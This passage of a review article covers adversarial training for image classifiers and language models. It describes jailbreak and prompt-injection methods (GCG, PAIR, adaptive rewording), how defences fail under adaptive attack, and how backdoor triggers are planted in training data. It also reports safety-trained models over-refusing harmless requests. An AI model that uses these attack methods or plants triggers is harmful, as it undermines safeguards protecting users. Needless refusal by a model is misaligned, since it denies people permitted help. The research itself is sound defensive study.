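The standard ImageNet budget is 4/255, half as large. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) presented 38.61% as the best result so far, but *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had reported 47.60% a month earlier. By the end of 2023 the record was about 59.6%. Amini and colleagues' filter raised it to 62.12%, now the top result on the leaderboard.

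*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, January 2024) reported a higher score than the leaderboard's, 71.0% under AutoAttack on a subset of 5,000 test images, as RobustBench prescribes. The network's clean accuracy was 83.9%, so the attacks succeeded on about 15% of the images that it otherwise classified correctly.

Scores in different papers can differ by two or three points just because the test images differ. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for Swin-L, an adversarially trained network, on 1,000 random images. What appears to be the same network scored 59.56% on the leaderboard before Amini and colleagues modified it.

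### What produced the gains

Extra images seem to have contributed most. Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 photographs and synthetic ones from an image generator (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real photographs only, 73.8% with nine synthetic images for every real one, and 73.6% with synthetic images alone. The nine-to-one mixture also raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so other networks probably gain less from extra images.

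Larger networks and longer training also improved robustness. From a baseline of 71.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points with a larger network and by 1.2 with three times as much training. The larger network reached 75.0% when trained for five times as long.

Earlier researchers often used computation inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the 2023 approach used too large a network for the amount of data. With the same amount of computation, they trained a network with 79 million parameters to 71.59% robust accuracy. The earlier network had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%.

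*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reported substantial gains in robustness from small design changes, such as replacing the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues relied on scale, using a billion parameters and more than a billion training images. The largest earlier adversarially trained networks had about 200 million parameters and were mostly trained on around a million images.

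More data and larger models also help somewhat without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks made visible changes to images, such as adding coloured masks, pasting in objects or applying artistic styles. The attacker had no access to the model's weights and could make changes of any size. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The fitted line for data falls from about 36% at the smallest dataset to 23% at the largest. The effects of data and model size are hard to separate because larger models tended to be trained on more data (a correlation of 0.59). Data quality also mattered. DINOv2-G, which was trained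 on a curated collection, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, slightly below the rates of models trained on about 155 times as much data.

### A projected plateau near 90%

If data and size helped this much, more of both might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted the loss with the formula

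L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted exponents imply that developers should increase N and D at about the same rate. Better synthetic images lower E, but only to about 0.5 even for images with the same statistics as real ones. Converted into accuracy, that gives a plateau near 90%.

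Reaching the plateau by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Training the record model took a little over 10²¹. The formula works well within the tested range: it predicted the loss on two datasets left out of the fit, and following its recommendations produced a record. But the plateau lies far beyond that range, and the estimate of it is extrapolated from a single family of networks. Wu, Song and colleagues' transformers have since beaten the best network in that family, and a different architecture may well have a different E.

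Some of the remaining errors are on images that people also misclassify. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best model. They were right about 64% of the time, on average about 25 percentage points less often than on the original photographs. If they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy under this attack would be about 90%, close to the projected plateau.

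The attack had made 727 images invalid by the study's criterion, because too few participants could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most participants gave the same wrong answer, because the altered image plausibly showed something else. With the invalid images removed, the model's robust accuracy is 79.5%. All three participants belonged to the research team, and the images were designed to fool the network, so 90% is a rough estimate of human accuracy. But the results do show that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images, since an attacker who turns a horse into a convincing picture of another animal hasn't exploited a flaw in the classifier.

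### Computation and lost accuracy

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually attacks each image with ten PGD steps, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate multiplies the computation per training step by nine. For all of training, Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. They reduced the computation by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size images with stronger ones. In a trial with a smaller network, shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels in the first stage cut the computation by three quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

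Robust models also make more errors on ordinary images. Papers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy but not how accurate the same network would be after normal training, so Bunzel matched each robust model to an ordinary one with the same or a similar architecture.

| Ranking | Average change in clean accuracy (points) | Range across models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | −7.6 | −15.8 to −0.1 |
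| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 norm, 0.5 | −3.5 | −8.0 to +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | −17.5 | −34.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | −8.5 | −20.5 to +0.4 |

About half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches barely changes the CIFAR-10 average under the maximum norm (−7.9) and reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points. The averages cover every model since 2018, so they overstate the loss for a good recent model. But about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts may have lacked, which hides part of the loss. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* made a cleaner comparison by training the same three networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, and found a loss of about 10%.

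### Must robustness and accuracy conflict?

These figures don't show whether the loss is avoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data it isn't.

In an illustrative example, each label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label in 95% of examples. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the noise cancels out over 10,000 of them, and the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03. This cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses the average from 99.9% to 0.1%, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

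Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. If the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones average −0.03, the input may be an attacked example with label +1 or an untouched example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to assign the same label in both cases. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error rate is δ, robust accuracy can't exceed δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

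The proof is sound, but it applies to data built so that the most accurate cues are fragile. Bunzel cites a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues which argues that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The limit in the proof also holds however many examples the classifier learns from, whereas on CIFAR-10 more data has raised clean and robust accuracy together. Wu, Song and colleagues found that the TRADES weight meant to exchange clean accuracy for robustness no longer did so at the upper end. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 71.3% to 70.7%.

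A good part of the loss on CIFAR-10 probably came from too little data and poorly chosen settings. It is still unclear whether any of it is unavoidable. The best robust models reach 93.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary ones. Researchers are still working on the conflict between robustness and accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its remedy with nine others from the previous five years.

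### Attacks outside the training budget

The fourth condition is that protection carries over to attacks that the developer didn't train on. It does so to a useful extent across norms. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network only against maximum-norm attacks, where it scored 71.0%. It also scored 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks, whose budget of 75 limits the sum of all the changes. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores were about 14 and 13 points above the previous best for networks trained only on the maximum norm.

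The overlap between the budgets probably explains much of this pattern. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 2 evenly over them can change each value by only about 1.3/255, well within the 4/255 limit used in training. The attacker could instead take four values from fully dark to fully bright, which far exceeds that limit. Under the ℓ1 norm the attacker can do this to 75 values, and the network's accuracy drops sharply.

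Rotations and colour shifts are even less related to the training budget, since a slight turn or change of hue can alter most pixel values by more than 8/255 and leave the object easy to recognise. Zimmerli and colleagues cite findings that small rotations and translations make leading models misclassify images, and that shifts in hue and saturation can reduce a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

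A developer can train on such changes, but the same problem recurs. Zimmerli and colleagues overlaid semi-transparent geometric patterns, similar to the stickers and patches that attackers use on real objects, on half of the training images for three ImageNet networks. The networks learned to cope with patterns in new shapes but not in new colours. People classified more than 93% of the masked images correctly, even at the strongest setting.

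Results are worse still when the attacker can choose among several kinds of change. *Auto-ART* cites the MultiRobustBench benchmark, in which the defended models did worse than random guessing when each faced its most damaging attack. Scores can fall below chance because the attacker looks for the change that makes the model wrong.

Robust networks still classify images very differently from people. Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many independent directions of variation exist among the images a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with around 20 for real photographs of a class. The images that network confidently labels as cats therefore spread through nearly the whole space of images. Many look like noise to a person, and some lie close to any photograph. Across 18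 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had fewer such directions, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do.

Reznik and colleagues compared robust ImageNet classifiers with people. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust classifiers give different confident answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people 49–51% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another. The average had to be 50%, since one of the two classifiers always matched the person's choice, but the most robust classifier did no better than the least robust. A fairer test involved 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

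## Adversarial training in language models

A language model such as GPT or Claude reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train it to refuse some requests, and evasion attacks are inputs designed to get around that training. In a jailbreak, the user words a harmful request so that the model complies. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them while working for the user.

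Adversarial training has the same min-max form here as it does for images. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write it in roughly this way:

minimise over θ: average over x of max_{x̃ ∈ A(x)} P(harmful answer | x̃; θ)

Here x is a harmful request and A(x) is the set of prompts that an attacker can make from it without changing its intent. For images, a program can easily check that no pixel has changed by more than 8/255, but checking that a prompt still has the same intent takes a person or another model. Counting changed words doesn't help, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while translating it changes every word and keeps the meaning. So the first condition for tractability, that the defender can specify the attacks, fails in its usual form.

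### Searching over words

PGD takes many small steps, which tokens don't allow, since there is no word a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens.

Gradients help somewhat in choosing which swaps to try, but the search is still slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a standard method, takes 500 steps with 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a sequence of only 20 tokens. By comparison, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually needs seven to ten gradient steps per image. The search for text attacks also finds weaker attacks. Small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably, and expert humans routinely outperform the automated methods. A developer who runs such a search inside the training loop therefore uses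 a lot of compute and still gets a poor estimate of the worst case.

### Attacking the model's internal representations

In 2024, researchers found a way to use PGD on language models after all. The first thing a language model does with a token is to look up its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can change by any amount, so a training program can perturb them instead of the words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective of this method, which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced as continuous adversarial training. Averaged over the training data, it is

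minimise over θ: −α · log [p(refusal | E(x) + δ*) / p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ*)] − log p(y′ | x′)

E(x) is the sequence of embeddings for a harmful request, and δ* is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The first term trains the model to favour the refusal over the harmful answer even under this perturbation. The second keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary questions x′ with good answers y′, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

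Latent adversarial training, also from 2024, perturbs the activations in the model's inner layers. As *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't require prompts that explicitly trigger the failure. (Researchers have tried it against backdoors for the same reason.)

Both methods restore a budget, but it no longer describes what an attacker can do. Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. Researchers also disagree on the size of the budget. Fu and Wang set ε to 0.05, while Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, set it to infinity and limited only the number of attack steps.

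It isn't obvious why training on impossible inputs should protect a model against real prompts. Fu and Wang offer an explanation from a simplified model, a transformer with linear attention that learns to do linear regression from N examples in its prompt. An attacker shifts the last M examples by up to ρ each. They prove that the expected worst-case error is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

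The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Because ε is in the denominator, larger perturbations of the embeddings during training lower the upper bound on the damage an attacker can do through the input. The argument is suggestive, but the singular values are those of the trained model and may change with ε, and a chatbot does much more than linear regression.

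The limit is also lower when no singular value is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of the singular values and called the method ER-CAT. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts for each jailbreak prompt. The table shows the success rate of GCG, one of their six attacks, and a win rate that measures usefulness. The win rate is based on how often a judge model rates the tested model's answers above those of an older reference model, so 50% means equal quality.

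| Model | GCG success: original | Continuous | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Continuous | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
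| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Continuous training made GCG less successful on every model, and took only about 6 to 16 minutes per model. But it also made every model less useful, drastically so for Mistral. ER-CAT restored much of Vicuna's usefulness, but on Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the win rate by 16 points and hardly improved robustness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because ER-CAT also used a smaller weight on the adversarial term (α = 0.1 instead of 0.5), which could by itself make a model more useful. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty on two models, they found no consistent effect. The experiments are better evidence for continuous training in general than for the theory behind ER-CAT.

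### Plain rewordings

A model that withstands an optimised string of tokens may still comply with a harmful request when someone rephrases it in the past tense or translates it. Hu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst perturbation near a given prompt, or the training prompts may not cover all the ways people can ask for the same thing. Continuous and latent training reduce the first error but do little about the second.

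To test this, they used a text generator to produce natural-sounding prompts for 100 harmful requests, alongside four other attacks. Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), trains on varied prompts from such a generator and also perturbs the embeddings. MixAT combines continuous attacks with attacks on tokens. Circuit Breakers, a defence from 2024, trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

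| Training method | GCG success | Success of natural prompts | Success of at least one attack | Compliance with safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT | 4% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

The last column covers harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. (Circuit Breakers had those requests in its training data, so its 67% means little.)

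Both parts of DAT seem necessary. Without the embedding attacks in training, natural prompts succeeded on 23% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 88%. More varied prompts also helped. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16, the success rate of natural prompts fell from 54% to 22%. The comparison partly favours DAT, though, because the hardest test used the same kind of generator as the training.

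The scores also depend heavily on who runs the attacks. Hu and colleagues reported that at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests against a DAT-trained Qwen2.5-14B. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released model, they got 44%, and the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes the prompts, rose from 0% to 35%. They caution that such comparisons depend on how testers implement PAIR and how many attempts they allow. AutoAttack's fixed settings largely removed this problem for small changes to images, but text has no equivalent.

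### Learning to refuse halfway through an answer

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also found that the DAT-trained model had become very likely to open with one stock refusal. Given plain harmful requests, it gave exactly the same reply in 99.66% of 100,000 samples. But once an answer had begun to comply, even for eight tokens, direct refusals disappeared. Most of the continuations were broken text, and a minority complied.

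They argue that this follows from the training objective. A model trained on a fixed refusal gets feedback only on the tokens of that refusal, and two models with the same training loss can behave in opposite ways elsewhere. In adversarial self-distillation, the model writes its own answer to an attacked prompt. A frozen copy of the model is given the original request, which it would refuse, and computes next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the first model also learns to recover after it has started to comply.

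With this method, at least one attack succeeded on 14% of requests for Qwen2.5-14B and 8% for Llama-3-8B. On the same tests, Llama-3-8B's rate was 47% with DAT, 96% with latent training and 98% with Circuit Breakers. The harmful requests in the tests were new, but the attacks came from the same families as those used in training. The results therefore give little evidence about the fourth condition, that protection carries over to attacks the model was not trained on.

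The training also made both models refuse more harmless requests. Compliance with safe requests fell from 84% to 31% on Qwen and from 80% to 44% on Llama. Qwen refused 68% of harmless prompts in the category for words with two meanings, up from 8%, and in one case called terminating a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it. Scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed, so testing with those exams alone would not have revealed the problem. Some of the gain in robustness may come from the increase in refusals, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly against jailbreaks.

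### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested a wider range of published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. The twelve defences included special instructions in the prompt, filters that screen text, and checks that rely on a secret. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The lowest success rate they report for an automated attack on a filter was 71%.

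Three of the twelve trained the model on attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign target prompt injections.

- Attacks on Circuit Breakers succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.
- StruQ failed in every case tested.
- Meta SecAlign had reported a success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Under adaptive attack the rate was 96%.

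Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early work on images, where training on weak or precomputed attacks also failed. They argue that adversarial training has brought meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack it optimises. The results on Llama-3-8B fit this explanation. Continuous and latent training optimise attacks inside the loop, and they made GCG much less successful, but natural prompts still succeeded on about nine requests in ten.

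People are still better than programs at breaking language model defences, while the reverse is true for image classifiers. In a competition organised by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke every defence in every scenario. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the same scenarios. People's advantage matters for the second condition because only an automated attack can be run millions of times in a training loop.

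### Judges that can't measure robustness

It is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded against a language model than against an image classifier. A classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but a language model's answer to a harmful request may be partly compliant, useless or evasive. Reading hundreds of thousands of answers takes people too long, so researchers usually have another language model judge them.

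*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared such judges with 6,642 human labels. The answers came from four models under several attacks, and a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged all of them as harmful. People rated 5,205 of them harmless. (The paper reports that 78% were harmful, but its counts imply that 78% were harmless.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of them scored a harmful answer above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

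"Coin flip" overstates the problem somewhat, because the study left out answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe. Those include the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. But attackers and testers act on the flagged answers, and an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved the attack that worked this way from most successful to least successful. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

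This affects several of the results above. Hu et al. and Akhondzadeh et al. both used StrongREJECT with the same threshold, so their attack success rates are probably too high. The error may differ in size between defences, because each one changes how a model writes and the human labels didn't cover adversarially trained models. Nasr et al. checked their successful attacks by hand, so their main finding doesn't depend on a judge. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) found that even the ranking of seven smaller models depended on how it measured success.

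### Frontier models in 2026

The strongest commercial models now resist most automated attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
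|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, guided by the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both of the above combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working, but attacks that adapt to the model's refusals still succeed, usually within one or two rounds and without a human expert. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, though the comparison isn't exact because Franco attacked it with a different and newer attacker model. The results for adaptive search also differ partly because some models replied more often than others. Among requests that drew a reply, the success rates were 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%.

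The measured success rate also depends on the choice of judges. The first version of the study, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported that adaptive search succeeded against Opus 4.8 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the revision. Among the five later judges, one confirmed 66.5% of the suspected jailbreaks and another only 20.0%. A model's developer and its attackers can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic had rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch.

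Developers' own figures also show progress, but not on every test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training techniques for robustness, but doesn't give enough detail to show whether they are a form of adversarial training. It also runs separate classifiers on top of the model, so the refusal rate doesn't measure the whole system. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result so far on an external test of prompt injection. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, however, it reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

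Success rates also rise with the number of attempts. VentureBeat summarised the prompt injection figures in Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. Extra safeguards reduced the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards.

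### Is evasion tractable without a bounded set of attacks?

Evasion has proved easier to defend against than poisoning largely because image researchers chose to study a set of attacks that a program can define, search and score. People who attack chatbots are not restricted to such a set.

A developer could add rewordings, translations and persuasion to the training as attackers discover them. Results on frontier models give this approach some support, since disguises that once worked now fail thousands of times in a row. But each addition covers only attacks that someone can already generate, and in the published experiments the model with the broadest protection also refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. A low success rate for today's attacks also doesn't limit how well later ones will work, as shown by the rise in attack success against Meta SecAlign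 from 2% to 96%.

Current evidence suggests that evasion is tractable when the set of possible attacks is bounded and a program can search it well. For open-ended text, developers can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but they cannot reliably measure how much protection remains against an attacker who adapts.

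## What adversarial training does to poisoned data and backdoors

Adversarial training assumes that the training data is clean and that the attacker acts only after the model is deployed. If the data has been poisoned, the procedure also generates adversarial versions of the poisoned examples and trains the network to give them the same labels as the originals. Depending on the kind of poison, this can cancel, preserve or strengthen its effect.

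### How a network learns a trigger

An attacker who could redesign a network might build a backdoor from two parts, one that classifies images and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classification when the trigger is present. Usually the victim chooses the design, so the attacker must get one ordinary network to learn both tasks from data. Gu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. As in their road-sign experiment, they added altered, relabelled copies of training images, but here the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner.

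They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. In every case the network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered test images, and its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above a clean network's. In a harder version, the trigger had to make the network add one to whichever digit the image showed, so the network still needed to recognise the digit. It gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network.

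A linear classifier shows why this is so easy to learn. The corner pixel is dark in every clean image, so its input is 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so only the altered copies change that pixel's weight, and they all push it towards the attacker's label. The weight grows until the pixel outweighs the rest of the image. Accuracy on clean images stays the same because the weight is multiplied by zero there.

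Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Deep networks seem to learn it in a similar way. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

The attacker doesn't need to control much of the data. The digit attack still worked when triggered copies made up 10% of the training set. *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) reports that patch triggers on CIFAR-10 worked every time when 1% of the training set (500 images) was poisoned.

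### The defender's objective when the trigger is unknown

Against evasion, the developer minimises the loss under the worst change within the perturbation budget. The equivalent for backdoors would be

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max_{τ ∈ T} L(F(τ(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ)

Here τ is an operation that adds a trigger, such as pasting a yellow square on a road sign, and T is the set of triggers the attacker may have chosen. A network with a low loss on this objective would classify a marked sign correctly whichever trigger in T the attacker had picked.

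The defender can't write down T, so the condition that the defender can specify the attacks isn't met. A trigger can be a patch, a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping. Text triggers can be words or phrases, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes others that put a sentence into a particular style or grammatical structure. Letting T include every possible change doesn't work either, because some changes would turn a stop sign into a genuine speed-limit sign, and the label yᵢ would then be wrong.

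Adversarial training also relies on the labels in the training data, so after a dirty-label attack it trains the network to classify the marked stop sign, and every image within ε of it, as "speed limit".

A developer with suspect data also can't measure how often a backdoor attack succeeds, because they don't have the trigger. The experiments below report attack success rates only because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

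The remaining condition is that the defender can generate the attacks. Suppose the defender correctly guesses that the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about 3.4 × 10²² such sequences (32,000⁵). Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years, and adversarial training would need a new search after every weight update.

This count alone proves little, however. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 levels, which gives as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible changes. PGD still finds a strong attack in seven steps, because the loss rises gradually as the pixel values change and the gradient gives the direction that increases it. Perhaps gradients could guide the search for a trigger as well.

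Defenders can remove backdoors triggered by small patches in images. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, used a gradient-based search to reconstruct possible triggers in a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, then retrained the network to ignore them. The success rate of a patch trigger fell from 100% to 0.1%. For a more complex watermark, it fell only from 99.7% to 39.3%.

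Triggers are harder to find in text, because gradients can at best suggest which tokens to swap. If a five-token trigger works only when every token is present, four correct tokens score no better than none, and the defender can only guess. Many backdoors also respond to imprecise versions of their trigger, so partial matches can guide the search, but a defender can't rely on this.

The search inside the training loop also looks for whatever raises the loss most. An undefended network has ordinary adversarial examples around almost every image, so the search won't necessarily favour the planted weakness. In practice, developers have therefore trained against sets of changes they know how to search, such as small pixel changes. Experiments are needed to show whether this protects against a trigger they have never seen.

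### Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Weng and colleagues added a patch to the corner of training images from one class and left the labels correct. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The poison rate was 5%, which on ImageNet presumably means 5% of the target class, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. They then trained one network normally and one with PGD on each dataset.

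| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the backdoor much more effective on all three datasets. It also let the attacker use less poison. With a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 88.9% of the time on the adversarially trained network and 15.2% of the time on the ordinary one. At the original 5% rate, even a single-pixel trigger worked 69.8% of the time on the adversarially trained network, compared with 31.1% on the ordinary one.

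The likely reason is that adversarial training makes much of the other evidence for an image's class useless, so the network relies more on the trigger. When the labels are correct, the marked images already contain plenty of evidence for their class, and an ordinary network can classify them with little use of the trigger. Much of that evidence is brittle, like the 10,000 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example, and stops being useful once PGD attacks every image. The trigger patch survives because a white pixel differs from a black background by 255 brightness levels, and an attack budget of 8 removes only 3% of that difference.

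Weng and colleagues reached a similar explanation by mapping how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. They treat a patch with its blue channel set to zero as an exception, because they regard this trigger as a brittle, pixel-level feature. Adversarial training raised the trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. But removing the blue from a bright region changes the pixel values by far more than 8 levels, so PGD can't erase this trigger either, and it also fits the explanation.

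Two defences that use a network's internal activations to find poisoned images were less accurate on the adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the share of removed images that were actually poisoned fell from 81.6% to 50.1% for one and from 100% to 48.2% for the other. The search for triggers worked better on the adversarially trained networks, where the complex watermark's success rate after retraining was 1.2%, compared with 39.3% on ordinary networks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary networks faced dirty-label poison and the adversarially trained ones faced clean-label poison.

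### Which triggers survive

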